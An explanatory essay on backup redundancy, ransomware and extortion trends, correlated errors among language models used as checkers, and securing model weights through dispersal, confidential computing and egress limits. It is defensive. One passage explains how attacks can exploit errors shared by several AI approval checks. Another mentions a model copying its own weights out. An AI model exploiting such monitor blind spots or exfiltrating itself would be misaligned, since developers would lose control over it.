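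Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He said this would normally take six months, and that business volume fell by 20% in the meantime. Deloitte says rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks, possibly because it counts work done after the reinstallation. *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers* (Paganini, 2018) reports that Maersk expected the attack to cost between $200 million and $300 million.

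### Why 150 copies were not enough

Replicas copy mistakes as well as intended changes, so if an administrator accidentally deletes a thousand accounts on one domain controller, the others soon delete them too. The same copying keeps the replicas up to date, which makes them very useful when a single machine breaks.

NotPetya could attack each controller directly because they all ran Windows and were connected to the same network, so it didn't need synchronisation to spread the damage. Synchronisation contributed by making a separate backup seem unnecessary.

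A short calculation shows why adding copies stops helping. Suppose that in a given year there is a probability q that one event destroys all the copies together. Otherwise, each copy fails independently with probability p. With n copies:

chance of losing everything = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

The table uses invented values of 10% for p and 1% for q.

| Connected copies | Chance of losing all, with no shared weakness | Chance of losing all, with a shared weakness |
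|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 150 | Practically zero | 1.0% |

When copies share a weakness, the first extra copy helps a lot, but the last 147 add almost no protection. An offline copy, which Maersk had by accident, adds much more because the shared event can't reach it. Even if it is unreadable one time in ten, it cuts the chance of losing everything from 1% to 0.1%.

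### Offline copies, immutable copies and version history

An organisation can protect its copies in several ways, which cover different dangers:

| Type of copy | Intruder with an administrator's password | Corruption that nobody notices for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | Can destroy it | The replica contains it too |
| Offline copy | Can't reach it until someone connects it | Recoverable if the copy is older than the corruption |
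| Immutable copy | Can't change or delete it before the set date | Recoverable if the copy is older than the corruption |
| Version history | Can often delete all the versions | Recoverable if the history goes back far enough |

An offline copy is only as recent as its last update, and it is exposed during the update. An immutable copy can stay connected, so software can add new copies every hour. But its protection depends on the storage system enforcing the retention date, and it also preserves any bad data it contains. Version history keeps a series of earlier states, which makes it easy to return to one from before a mistake. However, it is often on the same disk or in the same account as the original, so it may not survive an attack. These measures work best together, for example as a series of dated copies that nobody can delete for several months.

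How long to keep backups depends on how long an intruder may go unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025. Railway keeps its daily backups for six days, so in a typical case every daily backup still available to a customer would date from after the intruder got in.

Such a backup may contain something the intruder left behind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist who used Claude to attack European parties, media and think tanks. The activist tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have reinfected the system. Cohesity (2026), which sells backup software, ran malware in its laboratory to test its effect on scheduled backups. Some jobs failed and others were unaffected. Cohesity considers the most dangerous result to be a job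 that reports success but has saved encrypted or corrupted files, which gives people less reason to investigate than a failed job would.

Practising a full restoration can reveal these problems and any missing pieces. Maersk had good backups of most servers but feared it could not use them without the domain controllers. A rehearsal that began with empty machines would probably have revealed this dependence. Kutscher advises companies to separate their backup systems from Active Directory, the Microsoft service that domain controllers run, and to use immutable storage. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the company's logins may control its backups too.

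Confidence in recovering from a cyber incident seems to be a poor guide to actual recovery. A 2026 survey of more than 900 senior managers, paid for by the backup software vendor Veeam, found that 90% were confident their organisation could recover (StorageNewsletter, *Veeam Report Reveals a Market-Wide Shift*). Only 28% of ransomware victims had fully restored their data, and victims recovered 72% of the affected data on average (ITPro, *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery*). The two groups differ because the 90% includes managers whose organisations had not been hit by ransomware.

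The survey also linked tested recovery to better outcomes, but Compare the Cloud reports that full recovery was more common where the security budget had grown (40%) than where it had stayed flat (16%). Organisations that test their recovery may be the ones that can afford better protection in general.

### What ransomware does to recovery

Kutscher writes that ransomware groups in 2025 systematically attacked backups, login services and the software that manages virtual machines. They also deleted backups from cloud storage. He calls this "recovery denial", since victims who can't restore have to choose between paying the ransom and rebuilding their systems.

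It is harder to say how often attackers reach the backups. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* reports that 88% of ransomware victims had backups and 69% had mostly usable ones. The difference is only an indirect measure of the damage attackers did, because a backup can also be unusable if it is old or incomplete.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covers recovery in detail but gives no figure for attacks on backups either. Sophos, a security company, paid the research firm Vanson Bourne to question 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases. Of those victims, 66% used backups to recover and 48% paid the ransom and got data back. The two figures total 114%, so at least 14% did both. Only 2% recovered nothing.

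Recovery cost victims $1.7 million on average, excluding any ransom. This includes victims that stopped the attack before encryption. The median was $375,000, so a few very expensive cases raised the average. Just over half of victims recovered within a week, and 83% within a month. Sophos does not compare victims that lost their backups with those that didn't, so its figures can't show how much losing a backup adds to the cost.

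Sources also disagree on whether victims are getting better at restoring from backup. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The share of victims in Unit 42's cases that restored from backup rose from 11% in 2022 to nearly half in 2024. In Sophos' surveys for roughly the same years, the share fell from 70% to 54%, before the recent rise to 66%. Unit 42 probably sees more of the victims who couldn't cope alone, while Sophos surveys a wider range, so the improvement may be real among the worst-hit organisations without being a general trend.

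### Language models in extortion

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organisations within about a month. The Japan Times (2025) lists government bodies, health care, emergency services and religious institutions among the victims. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Foils AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree* explains that the attacker encrypted nothing and instead threatened to publish the stolen data.

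Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also describes a case involving encryption, in which a criminal with only basic coding skills was selling ransomware that AI had written.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes larger operations by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. They also accessed an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

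One affiliate broke into an online software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. It also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of this work. People still mostly chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Another group stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million by extortion or selling the data. It later attacked around 30 AI companies in four days.

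These cases show that a few people can now handle many victims at once, but not what share of extortion involves AI, because they are the ones Anthropic considered most notable among those it detected on its own service. One intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Such speed leaves defenders less time to respond, which strengthens the case for putting copies out of reach before an attack begins.

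There is less evidence that models play a large part in ransomware that encrypts data. Sadayappan and colleagues list three criminal services that advertised AI features in 2025. One reportedly analysed victims and helped with negotiations, one supposedly included a chatbot of unclear purpose, and one allegedly searched for ways to pressure victims. Kutscher attributed the vast majority of breaches to ordinary human and system failures, and did not consider 2025 the year in which AI became their direct cause. His assessment predates the operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2026.

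### Stolen data

Backups can replace data that an attacker has destroyed, but they can't make stolen data secret again. Backups therefore do nothing to prevent the threat in most of the cases in Anthropic's reports.

Extortionists seem to be relying less on encrypting data and more on stealing it. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* (2026) reports that attackers encrypted data in 78% of its extortion cases in 2025, down from around 90% or more in earlier years. Mandiant suspected data theft in 77% of ransomware cases, up from 57% in 2024, according to Sadayappan and colleagues. They suggest that criminals may find theft a more reliable source of income now that more victims can restore their files.

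Sophos' survey reported a much lower rate of theft than Mandiant. Attackers both encrypted and stole data in 16% of the attacks, or about 29% of those involving encryption. The rates may differ because Mandiant investigates serious intrusions and counts suspected theft, while some of the people Sophos surveyed may not have known that data had been stolen.

Paying a ransom does not reliably prevent disclosure. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that when police took down the LockBit ransomware group in 2024, they found data it had promised to delete. In June 2026, criminals stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid for their deletion, but a different group had kept samples of the data and the names of the affected companies.

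Victims seem to be drawing the same conclusion. Coveware, which Veeam owns, helps companies respond to extortion. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of its clients paid when the attackers had stolen data without encrypting it, a record low. The average payment across all types of attack still rose to almost $1.9 million, largely because of a campaign against law firms with very sensitive files. The median was $150,000.

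An organisation can limit theft by restricting what an intruder can read and send out, using measures such as least privilege, network segmentation and egress control. It can also delete data it no longer needs, including from old backups. Keeping immutable copies for a long time conflicts with this, because the organisation, like an intruder, can't delete them early.

### Different programs that make the same mistakes

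Maersk's controllers could all fail together partly because they ran the same software. Using different software for each copy or check might prevent one flaw from affecting them all. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in an experiment published in 1986.

Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and as many as eight did on a few. Joint failures would have been far rarer if the programs had failed independently. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different students made mistakes in the same places.

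Shared failures affected only about one random input in 800, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and can keep using any that works.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered incorrectly picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. In another set, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

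Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had also found that models' wrong answers were systematically related.

These percentages cover only exam questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how likely a second model is to miss an attack that fooled the first. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, which would produce some agreement even between models that had nothing in common.

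Kim and colleagues tested models as judges, which is closer to a security check. When one model graded another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company.

If the shop has a second model approve its assistant's actions, and later adds a third, the formula for lost copies also applies. Here q is the share of attacks that fool every model, and p is the chance that any other attack fools a particular model. The table uses an invented value of 5% for both, and compares the results with those for models that are fooled equally often but independently.

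| Models an attack must fool | Attacks that succeed if errors are independent | Attacks that succeed with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The second model stops nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the third adds almost nothing. In this example, three models together let through one attack in 20, far more than the one in a thousand predicted by multiplying their separate error rates. An attacker who can find the shared errors and deliberately exploit them would succeed even more often.

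A designer can reduce the overlap by choosing models from different companies, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that some will remain. Giving the checking model different information should help more. If it sees only the proposed refund and the order record, the wording of a customer's email can't influence it directly. Xiang and colleagues recommend a similar approach.

A check that doesn't use a model, such as a fixed cap on refunds, offers the clearest separation, but the assistant must not be able to change the cap. If its credentials let it raise the cap, an attacker who fools the assistant can get past the cap too.

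## Model weights and the choice between many copies, one vault and dispersed pieces

Maersk needed another copy that the attack could not reach. But every extra copy a language model developer keeps also gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls safeguards "effectively meaningless" once people can run the weights themselves.

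A developer that lost every copy of a model's weights could train the model again if it still had the data and code, but this would be expensive. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A developer can't undo a theft of the weights. It also can't lock them away to prevent one, because customers expect answers at any hour and every data centre that serves them needs the whole model.

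This conflict applies only to models whose developers keep the weights private. Once a developer has published the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, guarding particular copies serves no purpose.

### RAND's five security levels

Most later work on weight security starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report based on interviews with more than 30 experts. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a developer could probably stop, and lists measures for each. The table shows a few of these measures.

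| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where the weights may be |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mainly in the data centres of cloud providers |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | In a few centrally managed locations |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in their routine operations | In physically separate setups with hardware limits on output |
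| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | On a completely isolated network, or in special tamper-proof devices |

At SL3, RAND lets a developer keep separate copies of the model weights for training, research and serving customers instead of holding them in a single vault. Researchers can't make further copies themselves. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy, and at most 20 people should be able to make one. RAND warns that a thief needs only one badly guarded copy, however secure the others are.

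Most of the people who work with a model don't need to read the file itself. SL3 therefore replaces direct access with one of three arrangements:

- Staff use only services that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns text.
- They run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server releases very little output, for example 400 KB an hour.
- They work freely on an isolated computer, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices.

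The review of services has to be strict, because a user could copy the whole file by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight. According to RAND, many popular tools for debugging and for studying how models work would be incompatible with all three arrangements, because they need full access to the weights.

At SL5, the top level, secrecy comes before availability. If a service fails, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault, even if customers are waiting. RAND did not think anyone could achieve SL5 in 2024.

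The levels summarise expert opinion, and nobody has tested them against real attackers. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others thought that number was unnecessarily small or unworkable.

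### What developers have disclosed

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company had begun to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold them. In an accompanying report, Anthropic reserves the right to change these measures, or to switch them off for a model that turns out not to need them.

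*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), published by Google DeepMind a month earlier, recommends a similar design, in which other programs reach the weights only through a narrow interface, where the developer also checks for theft. This is advice to developers from the company's researchers, so it doesn't show how Google stores its own weights.

The strictest published design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consults security staff from AI developers and former government officials. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion. It places every system that directly uses the weights in a "weight enclave" on a network with no outside connections. A developer may have several enclaves, but each must fit inside one building or site.

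Anything too large for an enclave's limited network link must leave on encrypted disks. This would be difficult for developers that train one model across several distant sites, because the sites constantly exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might instead exchange updates once a day by carrying disks between them, but they call the idea speculative and ask readers for better ones.

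The draft can restrict availability this much because it is mainly for a developer that uses its best model to automate its own research and gets less of the model's value from serving customers. A company whose income depends on a public service would find the same rules much harder to accept.

Current practice is probably well short of this. In *Security*, an undated talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She noted that the companies don't publish their security levels, so her estimate is an informed guess.

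Reports about OpenAI suggest that strict weight security alone would be of limited use. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, former employees said that anyone with access to the company's code could also see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and one source said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

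Such details are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, but its research ideas are spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer can describe a new training method in conversation but can't memorise a terabyte of numbers. Several of the defences below are possible because the weights are so large.

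### Splitting a secret into shares

Dispersed storage can protect model weights against loss, as many copies do, and against theft, as a single vault does. The owner splits the file into n pieces, stores them at different sites, and can rebuild it from any k of them.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for doing this with small secrets in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three shares should reveal it. The owner picks a random number, say 4, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at 7:

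f(x) = 7 + 4x (mod 11)

"Mod 11" means that the numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, as hours do on a clock. The three shares are f(1) = 0, f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 8. Someone with the first two shares can see the line rise by 4 at each step, so f(0) must be 0 − 4, which wraps around to 7.

A thief with only the second share knows that f(2) = 4. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope gives a line through that point, so all 11 secrets are still equally likely. More computing power would not help, because the share contains no information about the secret.

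For a higher threshold, the owner uses a curve with more random numbers:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here s is the secret, the a's are random, and p is a prime larger than both the secret and the number of shares. Any k points determine the curve, but k − 1 points give no information about s.

This perfect secrecy requires every share to be as large as the secret. A 1 TB file split among five sites would therefore take up 5 TB, as much as five full copies.

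### Smaller pieces, which leak

Michael Rabin's information dispersal method, published in 1989, uses nearly the same arithmetic but replaces the random numbers with data. Suppose the file contains the numbers 7 and 4. The owner can use both to form the line above, 7 + 4x, and store the same three results, 0, 4 and 8. Any two results are still enough to recover the line, and therefore both numbers. Each site now stores one number for every two in the file, so each piece is half the size of the file.

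If any k of n pieces can rebuild the file, each piece is 1/k of the file's size, and the pieces together take up n/k times that size. With five pieces, any three of which are enough, the five sites together store 5/3, or about 1.67, times the file's size. No method that rebuilds the file from any three of five equal pieces can use less storage, because three pieces together must contain at least as much data as the file.

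Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon described the underlying code in 1960 as a way to correct errors in transmitted data. Storage engineers use Reed-Solomon codes as erasure codes, which rebuild pieces known to be missing. They often arrange the code so that the first k pieces are the original file cut into k parts. The other n − k pieces contain calculated values used to rebuild missing parts.

Neither method keeps the data secret. If the first k pieces are parts of the original file, a thief who breaks into a site holding one of them can read it. Rabin's version mixes the numbers but still leaks information. A thief who holds the second piece, 4, and knows or guesses that the file's first number is 7 can solve 7 + 2b = 4 (mod 11) and learn that the second number is 4. With Shamir's method, the corresponding calculation would reveal only the random slope.

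RAND warns that a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from as little as a quarter of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model, in which different parts of the network specialise in different inputs. Many models use this design. If the threshold for rebuilding the weights is three pieces, a single unencrypted piece could contain a third of them.

The usual repair, which Hugo Krawczyk described in 1993, combines both methods:

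1. The owner encrypts the file with a random key.
2. An erasure code splits the encrypted file into pieces, one for each site.
3. Shamir's method splits the key into shares, and each site gets one of these too.
4. The owner deletes the original file and the whole key.

A thief with two of the five pieces then has up to two-thirds of an encrypted file and two key shares that reveal nothing about the key. The key is only 32 bytes long, so storing it by this less space-efficient method takes almost no extra space.

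| Method for a 1 TB file, any three of five | Each site stores | Total | What two sites reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's sharing of the whole file | 1 TB | 5 TB | Nothing |
| Dispersal without encryption | 333 GB | 1.67 TB | Up to two-thirds of the file |
| Encryption, dispersal and a shared key | 333 GB and 32 bytes | 1.67 TB | Nothing useful unless someone breaks the cipher |

Sharing the key among several servers is as important as encrypting the file. If the owner kept the key on one server, a thief would need only that server and enough of the pieces, and if a fault destroyed the server, every piece would be useless.

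### Comparing the three options

Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of permanently losing its data and a 5% chance per year that an intruder copies all of it. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that sites fail independently.

With three full copies, the developer loses the model only if all three sites fail:

0.01³ = 0.000001, or one in a million

But a thief needs only one of them:

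1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

With five encrypted pieces, the thief needs at least three. There are ten ways to choose three sites out of five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The same formula with 1% instead of 5% gives the chance of losing three or more pieces, which would make the file impossible to rebuild.

| Option | Storage | Lost | Stolen | Stolen, with a shared administrator account |
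|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vault | 1× | 1 in 100 | 5% | 6.0% |
| Three copies | 3× | 1 in 1,000,000 | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Five pieces, any three suffice | 1.67× | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.12% | 1.1% |

Dispersal makes theft about 120 times less likely than three copies do and takes up little more than half the storage. It makes loss ten times more likely, but one in 100,000 is still very low, and a developer could reduce it by choosing a lower threshold:

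| Pieces needed out of five | Storage | Lost | Stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (five full copies) | 5× | 1 in 10 billion | 22.6% |
| 2 | 2.5× | About 1 in 20 million | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.67× | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 1.25× | About 1 in 1,000 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1× | 4.9% | 0.00003% |

The last column of the first table adds a 1% chance that an intruder takes over an administrator account that opens every site. This hardly changes the result for three copies, which were already easy to steal. For the dispersed pieces, it makes theft almost ten times as likely. About nine-tenths of the risk then comes from the account, so better locks at the individual sites would do very little to reduce it.

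If the same account can also delete data, the chance of losing everything rises to about 1% for every option with several sites. Maersk suffered this kind of common-cause failure. The developer therefore needs a different administrator for each site, and preferably different software. The SL5 draft applies this idea to the links between sites by requiring traffic to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

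The risk to the developer also grows over time, because a patient thief can collect pieces. Over ten years, the chance that an intruder enters any particular site at least once is about 40%. The chance of this happening at three or more of the five sites is 32%, compared with 0.12% for a single year.

Replacing the key shares every year prevents this. The owner can create new shares of the same key that don't work with the old ones, and have every site delete its old share. A thief must then break into three sites within the same year, and the chance of that in ten years is about 1.2%. The sites exchange a few dozen bytes each and can leave the large pieces of the file as they are.

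### Running the model means putting it back together

All these figures are for stored weights. A data centre that runs the model needs all the weights, decrypted, because the model calculates with them to answer a question. Some cryptographic methods can calculate with shares without combining them, but they are far too slow for serving a large model. A running model is usually spread over many chips, but this doesn't protect it the way dispersing stored shares does, because the chips are in one place under the same administrators.

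Suppose the developer runs its model in two data centres and keeps three more copies as backups, and each of the five copies has the same 5% risk of theft. The chance that at least one is stolen is 22.6%. Dispersing the backups cuts this to 9.9%, nearly all of it from the two running copies. Dispersal can protect backups, retired models and snapshots saved during training, but not the copies in daily use.

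Confidential computing tries to protect model weights while they are in use. Ordinary encryption covers data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the rest of the computer can't read, even if an intruder controls the operating system.

The weights' owner has to know what code is running in the protected environment before handing over the key. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the code, a step called attestation. A key server checks the signature and releases the key only if the code is on an approved list. RAND adds that this code must be unable to output anything except the model's answers, since a carelessly written program will leak the weights even from a protected environment.

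The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use on the chips that run AI models. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Manufacturers also don't claim to protect against physical tampering.

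Another gap is that approved operations may be harmful in combination. For example, one operation might copy numbers into a part of memory whose contents another operation sends out. Checking each operation separately would not reveal the problem. Thiergart and colleagues describe an experimental design, Ascend-CC, that also checks the order of operations. A developer could also allow only larger blocks of code that it has verified as a whole, which avoids waiting for new chips but makes the software more complicated.

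For SL5, RAND proposes going further and building a device that can run and fine-tune a model but has no function for releasing its weights. Banks and certificate authorities already keep their most important keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules. RAND knew of no such device for AI models.

Confidential computing and dispersal can work together. Each site could release its key share only to hardware that passes attestation, so no administrator would handle the whole key. But every data centre probably uses the same type of chip, so one flaw in it could expose all the running copies.

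### Limiting how much data can leave

Because model weights are large, a limit on outbound volume can make them harder to steal. This limit restricts how much data can leave, whereas the allowlists around Claude restrict where it can go. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB by any method. The same limit applies to a model that tries to copy itself out, a threat that Thiergart and colleagues also mention.

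The time a thief needs to copy a file is its size divided by the transfer rate. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 100 Mbit/s it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The table compares this with the times at slower limits, including three that RAND gives as examples.

| Limit | Time for 1 TB | Time for 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days |
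| 50 GB a month (SL5, isolated network) | 20 months | 5 months |
| 5% of the full weights a year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years |
| 400 KB an hour (SL3, for one server's output) | 285 years | 71 years |

At 100 Mbit/s, a thief could finish copying the weights over a weekend, before anyone investigated. With a limit of 1 Mbit/s, the theft would have to go unnoticed for three months. The limit doesn't detect theft, but it gives the developer's other defences far more time to do so.

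A thief may accept a compressed version of the weights. RAND advises assuming that models still work well with four bits per weight, a quarter of the size of a model that uses 16. As a further safety margin, it suggests treating the useful part of the file as at most a tenth of its full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also recommends strict upload limits, which must be tighter the more a thief can compress the weights.

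The RAND figures are not entirely consistent. For a 1 TB model, the SL5 limit allows 50 GB a month, while the SL4 limit allows only 50 GB a year. But the SL5 limit applies to a network with no outside connection, and several people must approve anything that leaves it.

An intruder must not be able to raise the limit, just as with the shop's cap on refunds. RAND suggests using cables that can't carry data faster than the limit, and the SL5 draft also requires a hardware limit.

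A public service also needs bandwidth for ordinary use, which makes strict limits difficult. If 10,000 people are reading answers at once and each answer arrives at 200 bytes a second, the service sends out 16 Mbit/s. A thief who could use that whole allowance could steal 1 TB in less than six days. If the service could compress its text to a tenth of the size, a limit of 1.6 Mbit/s would be enough, and the theft would take 58 days.

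*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that text usually compresses much better than weights, so compression helps the defender more than the thief. It proposes letting the most capable model send out only a few bits, as answers to questions from a weaker model. The weaker model would write the full text and could have a looser limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest simpler ways to send out less data, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. These methods don't help much with a service that produces video.

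The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would achieve little and badly disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic has adopted them, though it called its first version preliminary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes also requiring each outgoing message to match an incoming request, so that a server can't start sending data by itself.

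A volume limit on the network can't stop someone from walking out with a disk, or from learning from the answers a model is supposed to give. In distillation, someone trains a second model on the first model's outputs, copying many of its abilities without copying its weights. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning for this purpose. In the company's own tests, the average success rate of such attacks fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The defence against these attacks relies partly on recognising them, so it is less dependable than limiting how much data a cable can carry.

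Volume limits also slow the developer's own recovery. Rebuilding a 1 TB model from three pieces requires each site to send 333 GB, which takes about seven hours at 100 Mbit/s but 31 days at 1 Mbit/s, even if all three send at once. A developer that combines dispersal with strict limits would need to carry the encrypted pieces on disks, as the SL5 draft requires for other large transfers, and should rehearse doing so.

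### Where dispersal is in use

Large storage services routinely use erasure codes, but mainly to save space. Facebook's f4 system, which stores old photos and videos, adds four calculated blocks to every ten blocks of data, so it can lose any four of the fourteen without losing data. Backblaze, a backup company, spreads each file over 20 machines and can rebuild it from any 17. Those machines are in the same data centre, so this protects against broken disks but not against an intruder or a fire.

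Tahoe-LAFS, an open-source storage program, is closer to the design described above. It encrypts each file and, by default, splits it into ten pieces, any three of which can rebuild it. The user keeps the key, so the people who run the storage servers can't read the file even if they pool their pieces.

Secret sharing is common for small, valuable secrets. HashiCorp's Vault, a program in which companies store passwords and keys, by default splits the key that opens it into five shares and requires three of them to unlock it. The organisation that manages the internet's central directory of names gives parts of a recovery key to seven people around the world, and using the key requires five of them.

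Developers disclose little about how they store their weights, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them disperses its backups. RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft both rely on a few well-guarded places that each hold the whole model.

A developer may not need to disperse the file itself. Suppose it keeps full copies of the encrypted weights at three of its five sites and splits the key among all five, so that any three shares recover the key. Any three sites include at least one with a copy, so the chance of theft is again 0.12%. The chance of loss is also the same, because the developer can recover the model unless three or more key shares disappear.

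Dispersing the file as well would therefore mostly save storage, in this case 1.33 TB. The same proportional saving would be worth a lot of money to a service with billions of photos, but it is trivial for a model that cost $78 million to train. Dispersal does keep a thief from getting the complete encrypted file, which would matter if the key leaked later. Otherwise, a developer gets most of the protection by splitting the key among several holders, and its hardest problem is still protecting the copies that have to run.
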